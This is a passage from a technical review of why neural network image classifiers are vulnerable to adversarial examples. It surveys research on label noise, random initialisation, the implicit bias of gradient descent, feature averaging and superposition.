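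Dong and colleagues tested the idea by using an adversarially trained network to perturb CIFAR-10 images once, then running standard training on those fixed images. Overfitting appeared even though training involved no attacks. Random noise with a much larger budget did not cause it, so altering the images is not enough. Overfitting was weaker when the perturbation budget was smaller or the images' classes were clearer, as expected if ambiguity is the cause. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) likewise found much less robust overfitting at a budget of 2/255 than at larger ones.

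If labels cause robust overfitting, better labels should reduce it. Dong and colleagues replaced each fixed label with a set of probabilities based on the predictions of an adversarially trained network, so an ambiguous picture might be labelled 80% cat and 20% dog. This reduced robust overfitting across several datasets and architectures. They also found that a large network's robust error eventually fell again if training continued for more than 1,000 epochs, as can happen in standard training with many wrong labels.

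Wrong labels are probably not the whole explanation. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) lists two key factors in overfitting from earlier experiments: memorisation of non-robust examples, and solutions at which small changes to the weights raise the loss steeply. Averaging the weights over the course of training is only a partial remedy, as is early stopping. A separate failure, catastrophic overfitting, affects training with one-step attacks. In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, accuracy under PGD, a multi-step attack, fell from 45% to 0.5% in a single epoch, while the network continued to resist the one-step attack.

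However, *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) reviews proofs that linear classifiers and two-layer networks can fit noisy labels in adversarial training and still be nearly as robust as possible, provided the perturbations are moderate. These proofs don't contradict Hao and Zhang, who studied models trained without adversarial training.

More data has been the most effective remedy in practice. Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, found that adding images from an improved generator eliminated robust overfitting on CIFAR-10. Their best network trained on each of its 50 million generated images less than twice on average, so it had little opportunity to memorise wrong or ambiguous labels among them. But it trained on each original image about 400 times, which is easily enough to memorise wrong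 labels there.

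## The case for random initialisation and gradient descent

Neural networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples even before training, when their weights are random. Scarce data and wrong labels cannot explain this, because the network has not yet seen any data. Gradient descent, which adjusts the weights step by step to lower the loss, could remove the vulnerability, but researchers have proved that in several simplified problems it leads to a vulnerable network even though a robust one fits the same data.

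### Networks that have learned nothing

In a convolutional network, each layer applies the same small set of weights at every position in the image. Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, studied such networks with random weights and a single output whose sign is the predicted class. They proved that, with at least 95% probability, one gradient step on the input flips the sign. If most of the d input values are well away from zero, the L2 length of the step is at most a constant times the length of the input divided by √d.

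A 224 by 224 colour image has 150,528 values, and the square root of this is about 388. Ignoring the constant, the step is therefore about 1/388, or 0.26%, of the image's length. If spread evenly over all the values, it would change each one by less than 1 on the brightness scale of 0 to 255.

The proof has three parts, each of which holds with high probability:

1. The output is small. It is a sum of many random terms that mostly cancel, so its size is at most some constant a.
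2. The gradient of the output with respect to the input is large, with a length of at least some constant C.
3. The gradient is nearly constant nearby. Within a distance of 2a/C from the input, it changes by at most C/3, so its length stays above 2C/3.

An attacker who follows the gradient over a distance of 2a/C changes the output by at least (2a/C) × (2C/3) = 4a/3, which is more than a, so the sign flips. a and C do not depend on the size of the image, whereas the length of the image grows with √d. Daniely and Mehalel need a slightly longer argument to show that a single straight step is enough.

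A single random neuron is about equally fragile. If its d weights are each about 1 in size, its score for an input x is typically about ‖x‖ in size, and its weight vector has length about √d. Flipping the sign of the score therefore takes a change to x of about ‖x‖/√d, by the same arithmetic that makes linear classifiers vulnerable.

The theorem requires that the number of layers stay fixed as the image grows and that the number of channels (values per position) not increase much from layer to layer. The activation function, which each neuron applies to its weighted sum, must be smooth. This excludes the popular ReLU, which replaces negative sums with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Every layer, including the input, also needs a number of channels on the order of the logarithm of the number of positions. For 224 by 224 positions this logarithm is about 11, but a colour image has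 only three channels, so the theorem may not cover real photographs, and the 0.26% is best read as an illustration of scale.

Other architectures are fragile in the same way. Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, proved a similar result for two-layer networks, including ReLU networks, up to a very large width. Montanari and Wu (2022), in *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*, removed the limit on width and allowed a broad class of activation functions. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) covers convolutional networks in which only the first layer has to be random. The later layers can be anything that does not depend on the first, but the perturbations are larger and the proof gives no way to find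 them.

A randomly initialised network has learned no patterns from the data, so an attack on it cannot exploit a learned non-robust feature. Sensitivity to tiny changes therefore does not require such features. However, most of the perturbed inputs in these attacks do not fit the usual definition of an adversarial example, because an untrained network classifies the original input correctly only by chance.

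It is also unclear how much of this applies to trained networks, whose weights are not random and whose later layers adapt to the first. Training increases the network's scores for the right answers, which would move the boundary between the classes away from the images unless the gradient grew equally fast. Trained networks seem to be about as fragile as the theory suggests for random ones. For a CIFAR-10 image with pixel values of around 0.5, ‖x‖/√d is an L2 length of about 0.5, and adversarial perturbations up to that length reduced the accuracy of Ilyas and colleagues' standard network to 0.0%. This agreement may be a coincidence, since the theorem does not specify the constant.

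### Random weights that training never changes

Some of the initial randomness can survive training. Suppose the outermost pixels are black, with a value of 0, in every training image. The gradient for a first-layer weight is proportional to the input it multiplies, so the weights on these pixels never change. They have no effect on ordinary images because they only multiply zeros, but an attacker can brighten the border and exploit their random values.

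*Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (2023) generalises this argument. If all the training data lie in a linear subspace, a trained two-layer network has adversarial perturbations at right angles to that subspace. Starting with smaller weights makes the network robust to these perturbations, as does a penalty on large weights, which shrinks even the weights that the data do not affect.

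Such a perturbation depends on one network's starting weights, so it should rarely fool a network that started from different ones. The faults that Nakkiran's ensemble attack isolates fit this pattern, and Katzir and Elovici also attributed poor transfer to the starting weights. But photographs do not lie exactly in a linear subspace, and the paper leaves open what happens with curved sets. Nobody can yet tell from this theory how many of Nakkiran's bugs come from initialisation.

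### Which solution does training choose?

A large network can fit its training data in many ways, and a given training method tends to find particular ones. This tendency is called the method's implicit bias. Researchers have mostly studied it to understand why networks classify new data well, according to the survey *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (Vardi, 2022).

The main theorem concerns gradient flow, an idealised gradient descent with infinitely small steps. It applies to networks in which multiplying all the weights by a factor multiplies the output by a fixed power of that factor. Once such a network classifies all its training examples correctly and its loss is small enough, its weights θ keep growing, but their proportions settle. They approach a solution of this problem:

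minimise ‖θ‖² subject to yᵢ N(xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every training example

Here N(xᵢ) is the network's output for example xᵢ, whose label yᵢ is +1 or −1. The limit satisfies the first-order conditions for a minimum but may not be the true minimum.

For a linear classifier, this preference for small weights helps robustness, because the smallest weights that give every training point a score of at least 1 on the correct side also put the boundary as far as possible from the nearest training points. In a two-layer network, the smallest weights can put the boundary closer to the training points than it needs to be. *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2022) gives a simple example.

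One example has 3,072 training points in 3,072 dimensions. Each point has the value √3072, or about 55.4, in its own coordinate and zero everywhere else. Half the points are labelled positive and half negative. Each network has one neuron per point, and it adds the outputs of the positive points' neurons and subtracts those of the negative points' neurons.

In the robust network, the neuron for coordinate j outputs max(0, 2xⱼ/55.4 − 1). This is 1 for the neuron's own point and 0 for any input in which xⱼ is below 27.7. No perturbation of L2 length below 27.7 can switch off the right neuron or switch on a wrong one.

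In the fragile network, the neuron outputs max(0, xⱼ/55.4). It has half the weight and no offset, and it still outputs 1 for its own point, but all the other neurons are exactly at the threshold where they start to respond. Suppose an attacker perturbs a positive point by adding 0.072 to each of the 1,536 coordinates that belong to negative points. The neurons for those negative points each output only 0.0013, but together they lower the network's output from 1 to −1. The perturbation has a length of only 2.8. Because the fragile network has smaller weights, it ranks higher under the margin criterion.

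Vardi and colleagues proved that this happens for any training set of m points that are nearly at right angles to one another, if m is small enough and both classes are well represented. A single perturbation of length on the order of √(d/m), added or subtracted according to the label, flips the network's classification of every training point. A robust network would withstand perturbations of order √d.

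The theorem covers only training points, and for random data in d dimensions it allows only about √d of them. In experiments with up to d^1.5 points, or about 32,000 in 1,000 dimensions, at least 92% of the points lay on or close to the margin, and a single small perturbation flipped the network's classification of all of these. Widening the network from 100 to 8,000 neurons barely changed the size of the perturbation.

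### Clustered data

*The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) extended the result to new test points and much larger training sets. The data form k round clusters, whose centres are vectors of length √d nearly at right angles to one another. Each cluster belongs entirely to one of two classes, and a class can contain several clusters, as the class "animal" contains both cats and dogs.

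When the data come from k clusters in d dimensions and there are at least k·ln²(d) training examples, gradient flow on a two-layer ReLU network produces a classifier that is correct on nearly all new points. If both classes contain a fair share of the clusters, a perturbation of order √(d/k) changes the predicted class of nearly all of these points. A network with one neuron per cluster is just as accurate and withstands perturbations of up to √d/8. The gap in robustness between the two networks grows with the number of clusters.

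Neither mislabelling nor a lack of data can explain the fragility here. When the clusters are tight, a rule that copies the label of the nearest training point is accurate and withstands changes of order √d, so the training set contains enough information for a robust classifier. Network size, which matters in Bubeck and Sellke's theorem, isn't the cause either, because gradient flow reaches a fragile solution here at any width.

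The perturbation is a sum of all the cluster centres, with plus signs for one class and minus signs for the other. It depends on the data distribution rather than the particular network, so the same perturbation fools every two-layer network that gradient flow might reach. Unlike leftover random weights, this would explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks trained on different images, as Szegedy and colleagues found.

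The perturbation also contains real information about the classes, because it moves an "animal" towards the centres of the other class. The signed sum is therefore a useful, non-robust feature by Ilyas and colleagues' definition, but each cluster centre provides a robust feature. Goh's fragile feature for trucks and frogs was a similar sum.

The pattern in this case predicts the label, which makes it a feature, but relying on it is a fault of training, because a robust classifier with almost the same accuracy was available. The case therefore does not fit the usual division into bugs and features. In Ilyas and colleagues' Gaussian example, by contrast, the most accurate classifier is fragile.

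### Feature averaging

Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) proved in *Feature Averaging* that, on clustered data, gradient descent points every neuron for the positive class in nearly the same direction, the average of the positive cluster centres. It does the same for the negative class, so the network ends up with only two distinct detectors, however many clusters there are.

Suppose a network must separate eight kinds of animal from eight kinds of vehicle, and each picture has 16 measurements, one per kind. A typical cat has a cat measurement of 1 and zeros elsewhere. An averaging network adds the eight animal measurements and subtracts the sum of the eight vehicle measurements, counting a negative sum as zero. A network with separate detectors computes max(0, 2 × measurement − 1) for each kind, then adds the results for animals and subtracts those for vehicles. Both networks give the cat a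 score of 1.

An attacker now lowers every animal measurement and raises every vehicle measurement by the same small amount.

| Change to each measurement | L2 length of the change | Score, averaging network | Score, separate detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.0625 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.875 |
| 0.125 | 0.5 | −1 | 0.75 |

The averaging network responds to all 16 changes at once, while the network with separate detectors responds only to the change in the cat measurement. With 100 kinds instead of 16, a perturbation of length 0.1 would fool the averaging network. The network with separate detectors would still withstand any perturbation shorter than 0.5, because an attacker must either halve the cat measurement to turn off the cat detector or raise a vehicle measurement to 0.5 to turn on a vehicle detector.

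If averaging is the problem, finer labels should help, because a network trained to tell cats from dogs cannot merge the two. Li and colleagues proved that, for their clusters, gradient descent learns a separate direction for each cluster when each training point is labelled with its cluster instead of its class. Adding up the cluster probabilities within each class then gives a two-class classifier that withstands perturbations of order √d, the largest possible up to a constant factor.

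Finer labels alone don't guarantee robustness. Li and colleagues also constructed a fragile network that fits the finer labels almost perfectly, but gradient descent does not reach it, because its implicit bias with these labels favours the robust solution.

Li and colleagues tested the idea on images using ResNet18 networks and standard training. The task was to tell odd from even for handwritten digits, and the first five classes from the last five for CIFAR-10. They trained one network on the two-class labels and another on the original ten, then combined the second network's outputs into a two-class answer. Under PGD attacks with increasing L2 budgets, the network trained on ten labels was more robust on both datasets. Training on finer labels also improved robustness on synthetic clusters.

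In a further test on CIFAR-10, they replaced the last layer of a pre-trained ResNet18 with a small two-layer network. After training with two labels, the small network's neurons pointed about equally towards all the classes on their own side of the two-label split. After training with ten labels, each group of neurons pointed mainly towards one class.

The improvement shows that merging classes does some harm in real networks. But it doesn't show that averaging is one of the principal causes of fragility, as Li and colleagues claim. Carmon and colleagues' standard network also learned from ten labels, yet had no measurable robustness at 8/255. Networks might still average features within each class, for example across breeds of cat. Li and colleagues suspect that networks also combine meaningful parts of an object into one fragile feature in more complicated ways that their theorem does not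 cover.

### Changing the activation function

Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, kept the two-class labels and standard training but changed the activation function. Each neuron raises the ReLU output to a power p, then divides the result by the length of its weight vector to the power p − 1. Setting p = 1 gives an ordinary ReLU. With p = 3, a neuron whose weights point 60 degrees away from the input outputs a quarter of what a ReLU would.

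This changes what neurons learn early in training, when the weights are still small. For example, a neuron for the "animal" class might start slightly closer to cats than to dogs. With a ReLU, all the animal clusters that activate the neuron pull on it equally, so it turns towards their average. With p = 3, each cluster's pull depends on the square of the cosine of the angle between the neuron and the cluster, so the cat cluster pulls hardest and the neuron ends up aligned with it.

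Raising the measurements to a power also protects the finished network. In the example with 16 measurements, the attacker raised each vehicle measurement to 0.125. The cube of 0.125 is about 0.002, so all eight together lower the score by only 0.016. The cat measurement of 0.875 still contributes 0.67.

For K cluster centres scaled to length 1, Min and Vidal showed that an averaging classifier starts to fail at L2 perturbations of about 1/√K, while one with a separate cubed detector for each cluster withstands perturbations of nearly √2/2, or 0.71, regardless of K. In 2024 they conjectured, but did not prove, that training finds these two classifiers. Li and colleagues then proved, in a slightly different setting, that training a ReLU network finds the averaging classifier.

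Min and Vidal (2025), in *Gradient Flow Provably Learns Robust Classifiers for Orthonormal GMMs*, proved the other half for p > 2 and tight clusters. They also showed that no accurate classifier can withstand all perturbations of size √2/2, because the centres of opposite classes are only √2 apart. Gradient flow with the new activation therefore learns a classifier that is almost as robust as possible, without training on adversarial examples.

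The proof uses squared error instead of the usual classification loss. It also requires small starting weights, each clearly closer in direction to one cluster than to the others. Random starting weights do not meet this last condition in high dimensions, but networks trained from them still became robust in experiments.

The evidence on real images is more limited. When Min and Vidal trained a shallow network to tell odd digits from even ones, higher powers made it more robust to L-infinity attacks and slightly more accurate. But its neurons did not learn individual digits, so the explanation for the clusters does not fully apply. Min and Vidal suggest that the new activation preserves more variety in the network's internal representation. They also sorted the 256 classes of Caltech256, a set of object photographs, into ten arbitrary groups and trained a shallow network on features from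 a pre-trained ResNet152. Higher powers again improved accuracy and robustness. Neither test used the new activation throughout a deep network.

### Limits that training may never reach

The theorems of Vardi and colleagues and Frei and colleagues describe where the weights would end up after infinitely long training. Real training stops much earlier, and convergence to that limit can be extremely slow. Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026), in *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, studied a ReLU network with two neurons and two training points, one at −1 labelled negative and one at +1 labelled positive. The most robust boundary is at 0, and gradient descent approaches it, but for almost all starting weights the boundary's distance from 0 shrinks only as 1/ln(t), where t is the number of steps.

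The boundary lies at (b₂ − b₁)/(w₁ − w₂), where w₁ and w₂ are the neurons' weights and b₁ and b₂ are their offsets. As training continues, the numerator approaches a constant that depends on the starting weights, while the denominator grows only as the logarithm of the number of steps. Halving the boundary's distance from zero therefore requires squaring the number of steps, from a thousand to a million and then to a trillion.

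Smorodinsky and colleagues argue that larger networks are very unlikely to converge faster. This is plausible but unproven. If they are right, a network could remain fragile even in problems where the implicit bias favours robustness. But slow convergence also makes the earlier theorems less relevant to practice, because training may stop well before a real network reaches the fragile limit. Vardi and colleagues continually raised the learning rate and trained until the loss was below 10⁻³⁰, far beyond ordinary training. Li and colleagues avoid this problem by proving that averaging appears after a finite number of steps.

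### From two layers to deep networks

The theorem about small weights also covers many deep networks, but not those with skip connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer and add it to the output. Most of the experiments on adversarial examples use ResNets, which have such connections, and Vardi's survey describes the implicit bias of ResNets as poorly understood. The theorem also does not show that the deep networks it covers are fragile. Vardi and colleagues and Frei and colleagues each needed a separate proof that small weights lead to fragile solutions, and both proofs are for two-layer networks.

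The conditions on the data are also strict. In 3,072 dimensions, Frei and colleagues' conditions allow at most nine clusters, even if the centres are exactly at right angles and the standard deviation in each coordinate is only 1/√d. Li and colleagues require the number of dimensions to grow at least as fast as k¹⁰, which is ten billion for ten clusters, ignoring constants. Averaging seems to occur under much weaker conditions, since they found it in a synthetic test with ten clusters in 3,072 dimensions.

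One of Min and Vidal's 2025 experiments gives some direct evidence about depth. With 20 clusters in 2,000 dimensions, a four-layer ReLU network was also far from optimally robust. A linear classifier and a network that used tanh, another common activation function, were far from it too, whereas the two-layer network with p = 3 came close to the best possible robustness. Four layers are still few, and the data were the same idealised clusters. For deep networks on photographs, the most relevant evidence is the comparison between two and ten labels, which supports the mechanism but does not measure how much of the fragility it causes.

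Gradient descent does not always produce fragile networks. Adversarial training uses it, and Ilyas and colleagues used it to train more robust networks on their robust dataset. Whether it finds a robust solution depends on the data, the loss and the activation function.

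## The case for superposition: more features than dimensions

Gradient descent can produce a fragile network even when a robust one of the same size fits the data. Another explanation is superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has dimensions. The features then overlap, so an attacker can activate one by slightly changing many others. Experiments have shown that superposition is a cause of vulnerability in small artificial networks, but how much it contributes in real ones is still unknown.

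In work on superposition, a feature is a property of the input, such as stripes or a dog's snout, that a layer represents as a direction. The property need not predict the label.

### How features share dimensions

The output of a layer with m neurons is a list of m numbers, or a point in m-dimensional space. If feature i is present with strength aᵢ and has the direction vᵢ, the layer outputs

h = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₙvₙ

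The next layer can read feature j by projecting h onto vⱼ. If every direction has length 1, the reading is

aⱼ + the sum of aᵢ (vᵢ · vⱼ) over all other features i

The second part is interference. It is zero when all the directions are at right angles, but m dimensions allow only m such directions. With more than m features, some directions must overlap.

Overlap does little harm when features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs. In the simplest case, two features share one dimension and point in opposite directions, so a positive number stands for the first and a negative number for the second. One ReLU applied to the number recovers the first feature, and another applied to its negative recovers the second, unless both features are present at once. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that this method recovers nearly all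 of the features' variation as they become sparser. Without the ReLU, at least half the variation in each feature is lost.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed that ordinary training can lead a network to store more features than it has dimensions. The researchers trained small networks to compress five features of differing importance into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the features were almost always present, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and ignored the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two opposite pairs. At 90%, it stored all five, as a pentagon. Larger layers have room for far more features, because the number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

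### How harmless activations add up

Suppose a layer with 100 dimensions stores 900 features whose directions are spread as evenly as possible. The overlap vᵢ · vⱼ between any two directions then has a magnitude of about 0.094. Suppose also that half of the overlaps are positive. A neuron in the next layer detects stripes by projecting the layer's activations onto the "stripes" direction, subtracting 0.5 and applying a ReLU.

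An ordinary picture without stripes contains four other features, each at strength 1. Even if all four overlap positively with stripes, the reading is only 0.38, so the neuron outputs zero.

An attacker now starts from a blank picture and raises each of the 450 features that overlap positively with stripes by 0.02. Each one adds only about 0.002 to the reading, but together they add 0.85, so the neuron outputs 0.35 even though the picture still has no stripes. The change has an L2 length of 0.02 × √450, or 0.42. A change of the same length to the stripes feature alone would have left the reading below the threshold. Raising 450 features picked at random would typically move the reading by only about 0.03, because positive and negative overlaps cancel.

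If n features are spread evenly across m dimensions, the squares of one feature's overlaps with all the features, including its overlap of 1 with itself, add up to n/m. The best L2 attack of length ε therefore moves that feature's reading by ε√(n/m). With nine features per dimension, an attacker can move the reading three times as far as in a layer without superposition.

The arithmetic is the same as for the linear classifier, but here the extra weights are a side effect of having too few dimensions. Elhage and colleagues point out that superposition can be the best solution even with unlimited data, so more data may not remove these weights. In a deep network, an attacker can also exploit the overlaps at every layer, since features that are wrongly active in one layer become inputs to the next.

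### Changing superposition in toy models

Elhage and colleagues measured this vulnerability in networks trained to reproduce a list of features x. The network computes ReLU(WᵀWx + b), where W compresses the list into fewer dimensions. The weights leading to the first output are (1, 0, 0, 0, …) without superposition, but look more like (1, 0.1, −0.1, 0.1, …) with it. An attacker can then change the first output by altering any feature whose weight isn't zero.

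Elhage and colleagues limited the L2 norm of each attack to 10% of the average input's norm. Gradient attacks worked badly when features were very sparse, because the ReLUs output zero 99% of the time and then give no gradient. The researchers therefore calculated the best attack on each output from the weights and kept the most damaging one. As they made the features sparser, superposition appeared and vulnerability rose more than threefold, closely tracking the number of features per dimension.

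In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) extended the experiment to 100 features in 20 dimensions and used a more common attack, which adds a little random noise and then takes a single gradient step. They trained 30 networks on data that ranged from dense, with every feature always present, to sparse, with each feature present in 10% of inputs. Vulnerability again rose with superposition, except for a dip where the features formed opposite pairs. The dip may occur because each feature in such a pair overlaps with only one other, so an attacker has few small contributions to add up.

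Sparsity is an imperfect control, because changing it also changes the inputs on which the networks are tested. Gorton and Lewis argue that the change in inputs should hide the effect rather than create it, since sparser inputs leave fewer ReLUs open to attack. As a check, they also trained networks on an equal mix of ordinary and attacked inputs. At the same sparsity, these networks were less vulnerable and stored fewer features per dimension. In the pair they compared in detail, average interference was about twice as large in the non-robust network.

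The adversarially trained networks were often more robust than their number of features per dimension would predict, so the arrangement of the features matters as well as their number. Adversarial training is an inefficient way to remove superposition. In a brief trial, Elhage and colleagues needed attacks of 80% of the input's length to eliminate it.

### Indirect measures in real networks

Nobody has a complete list of the features in a real network, so researchers estimate superposition with a sparse autoencoder, a small, separate network that learns to approximate a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Gorton and Lewis reason that more superposition makes the activations harder to approximate, so a larger error suggests more superposition.

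Gorton and Lewis compared a standard ImageNet ResNet18 with versions adversarially trained at L2 budgets of 1, 3 and 5. When the autoencoder used the same number of directions per input, it reconstructed the activations of more robust networks with less error. Gorton and Lewis could think of no way for robustness to lower the error except by reducing superposition. But a robust network's activations might vary along fewer directions, which would make them easier to reconstruct however much the features overlap.

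In *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, Elimadi (2026) further trained copies of the language model GPT-2 Small, with and without attacks on the numbers that represent each word. An autoencoder reconstructed the activations of the copy trained with attacks with 2.65% less error, and the variation in those activations was concentrated in fewer directions. When choosing the right name to complete a sentence, that copy also used 26% fewer of the autoencoder's dictionary features.

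If attacks work through interference, they should activate many features at once. In the last stage of ResNet18, Gorton and Lewis found an average of 126 active dictionary features for ordinary images, 128 for the one-step attack and 351 for PGD examples. The PGD result fits the theory, but an autoencoder fitted to ordinary images might need more features to describe any unfamiliar activation.

Other measurements show that robustness does not always require less superposition. In *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) counted features by how evenly a layer's activity is shared among them. Ten equally active features count as ten, but if one of them dominates, the count is close to one. Adversarial training raised the count by up to a factor of two on simple two-class tasks and lowered it by up to 60% on ten-class tasks. Wide networks tended to gain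 features and narrow ones to lose them.

In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the early layers lost up to half their features, while the deep layers gained up to four times as many. So a network can become more robust while some of its layers become more crowded. This doesn't necessarily conflict with Gorton and Lewis's result. ImageNet has a thousand classes, and Bereska and colleagues would expect a network that has to separate so many classes to lose features. The two studies also use different measures, and both measures depend on how well the autoencoder finds the network's real features.

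### Attacks that follow the overlaps

In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) used classes as the features because a network's final layer gives each class a known direction. In their synthetic task, each input lists pieces of evidence for k classes, and the true class is the one with the largest total, so they could recompute the true class after any perturbation. The network compresses the evidence into m dimensions and then computes k scores.

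They proved that the best L2 attack from class A to class B changes the evidence for each class i roughly in proportion to

vᵢ · (v_B − v_A)

If all directions are at right angles, this is zero for every class except A and B. The attacker can then change the network's answer only by removing evidence for A and adding evidence for B, and by the time the answer changes, the true class has changed too. When the directions overlap, the attacker can also use evidence for unrelated classes, which changes the network's scores without making B the true class.

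PGD perturbations matched this formula closely, with a cosine similarity of 0.97 for six classes in two dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions. A value of 1 means the same direction, and random directions scored about 0. This is weak evidence because the network is linear and the formula describes the gradient that PGD follows. An attack that doesn't use gradients still reached a similarity of 0.55 with 90 classes.

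Stevinson and colleagues also varied the number of dimensions. With as many dimensions as classes, they found no adversarial examples in 1,000 attempts at any budget they tried. The table shows robust accuracy at a budget of 0.2 as the layer becomes more crowded.

| Dimensions in the layer | 1 class per dimension | 2 classes per dimension | 3 classes per dimension | 4 classes per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
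| Two | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| Five | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

The number of classes also increases along a row, which could make the task harder by itself, but it can't explain the whole decline. Eight classes in two dimensions gave 11.1%, while ten classes in five dimensions gave 87.2%. In another test, Stevinson and colleagues kept one class's direction at right angles to the others. Attacks between the remaining classes then didn't change the evidence for that class.

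### Why such attacks might transfer

If two networks' feature arrangements differ only by a rotation, their features overlap by the same amounts and the same attack works best on both. Stevinson and colleagues tested whether the data determine the arrangement. They trained networks from different starting weights on seven classes in two dimensions, and varied which kinds of evidence tended to occur together.

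When the evidence for each class was independent, the arrangements varied from network to network, and 5% of attacks transferred. When classes came in pairs whose evidence occurred together, 33% transferred. When every class tended to occur with its neighbours in a fixed circular order, the networks learned nearly the same arrangement, and 98% transferred.

Interference could therefore produce both adversarial examples that fool many networks and ones that fool only one, like those Nakkiran constructed. However, these transfer rates come from the synthetic task. Image classifiers trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 developed similar overlaps even from different starting weights. But when Stevinson and colleagues started from a network pre-trained on millions of other photographs, it classified CIFAR-10 almost perfectly, and the order of the classes varied at random between runs. If transfer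 depends on a shared arrangement in the final layer, attacks should transfer poorly between such networks.

### The untested direction

The experiments on ResNet18 and GPT-2 changed the models' robustness and then measured superposition, so they don't show that superposition causes vulnerability in real networks. That would require changing superposition and then measuring robustness, which Gorton and Lewis could do only in toy models because they knew of no way to adjust superposition in real ones.

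Stevinson and colleagues came closest by adding a narrow layer just before the class scores of image classifiers. In a vision transformer with this layer, an attack that turned a truck into a car also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship", as predicted from the overlaps. Across attacks on CIFAR-10, the correlation between the predicted and actual effects on uninvolved classes was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten. Some of the correlation at two dimensions is unavoidable, since ten scores computed from two numbers cannot move independently. The experiment shows that overlaps shape the side effects of an attack, but not that the attack needs them to succeed.

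Their robust accuracy figures, for an L-infinity budget of 2/255, are more direct evidence about the cause. The last column gives robust accuracy as a share of ordinary accuracy.

| Dimensions before the ten scores | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy | Share that survives the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 57.6% | 11.5% | 20% |
| 3 | 78.2% | 12.9% | 16% |
| 5 | 87.5% | 13.4% | 15% |
| 10 | 89.1% | 13.8% | 15% |

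Going from two dimensions to ten reduced the average overlap between classes from 0.61 to 0.12, yet the network hardly became more robust to attack. Stevinson and colleagues argue from this that vulnerability is not just a result of low capacity, because accuracy on blurred and noisy images did rise with the number of dimensions. But it also means that reducing superposition in the final layer barely helped. This does not refute the theory, since the earlier layers may still have had superposition, and Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, not that it is necessary.

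A decisive test would reduce overlap throughout a real network without reducing its capacity. As a step toward this, Bereska and colleagues propose changing a network's architecture to limit superposition and then measuring its robustness. In *Beyond Interpretability*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) separated the features of real image networks so that each neuron responded to fewer unrelated things. A classifier trained on these features with 90% of the labels randomly changed reached 48.1% accuracy on a 100-class version of ImageNet, compared with 34.4% for ordinary features. The separated features were also more robust to random noise in the images, though this is a poor guide to robustness against attacks.

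### Which features does adversarial training drop?

Gorton and Lewis did not explain why adversarial training reduces superposition. In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) proposed that this training makes a network discard non-robust features, so it has fewer features to store and they overlap less.

Elimadi used the same toy model, with 100 features in 20 dimensions. He multiplied the values of 30 randomly chosen features by 6 to make them robust, and those of the other 70 by 0.2 to make them non-robust. At all four sparsity levels tested, the adversarially trained network dropped exactly the 70 non-robust features. At the two sparsest levels, a network with standard training dropped none, so the non-robust features were not too small to store.

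The perfect match depends heavily on the chosen amplitudes. The loss is squared error, so ignoring a strong feature adds 30² = 900 times as much loss as ignoring a weak one. The attacker's budget was 10% of the average input's length, which comes mostly from the strong features. At the sparsest level, the budget was about 0.9, nearly five times the value of a weak feature when it is present but only about a sixth of the value of a strong one. An attacker could therefore erase or fake any weak feature but could not erase a strong one. With amplitudes such as 2 and 1, the two groups might separate much less cleanly. Elimadi notes that the networks can be sensitive to the ratio, and that the values were chosen partly to keep training stable.

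The task also has no labels. In Ilyas and colleagues' definition, a non-robust feature helps predict a class, but here it is just a faint number that the network must reproduce. Elimadi therefore calls the setup an approximation. The experiment shows that adversarial training can reduce superposition by removing fragile features, but it doesn't show that this happens in image classifiers.

### A rival to non-robust features, or their mechanism?

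Gorton and Lewis suggest that superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples. They argue that it can explain everything they know about adversarial examples, including why training on mislabelled adversarial images works, since the perturbations would contain combinations of useful features. Elhage and colleagues were more hesitant, because there are good explanations that don't involve superposition.

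Superposition cannot entirely replace the non-robust features account. The classifier in Ilyas and colleagues' Gaussian example has enough dimensions for both of its coordinates, yet it is vulnerable to adversarial examples. Vulnerability also occurs without superposition when gradient descent merges features that a network has enough neurons to keep separate.

Ilyas and colleagues attribute fragility to the feature itself. A faint texture, for example, is fragile because a small change to the image can reverse it, whichever network processes it. Stevinson and colleagues attribute fragility to how the network stores the feature, so the same feature could be robust in a network that gives it its own direction and fragile in one where it overlaps with others. In the stripes example, the stripes are a robust property of the picture, and only the network's representation of them is fragile.

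However, that reading is itself a useful, non-robust feature by Ilyas and colleagues' formal definition, so superposition would be one way a network comes to have such features. The two accounts are also hard to separate with the relabelling experiments. In Stevinson and colleagues' formula, the best attack exploits overlaps but also adds real evidence for the target class, so a second network could learn the true classes from that evidence.

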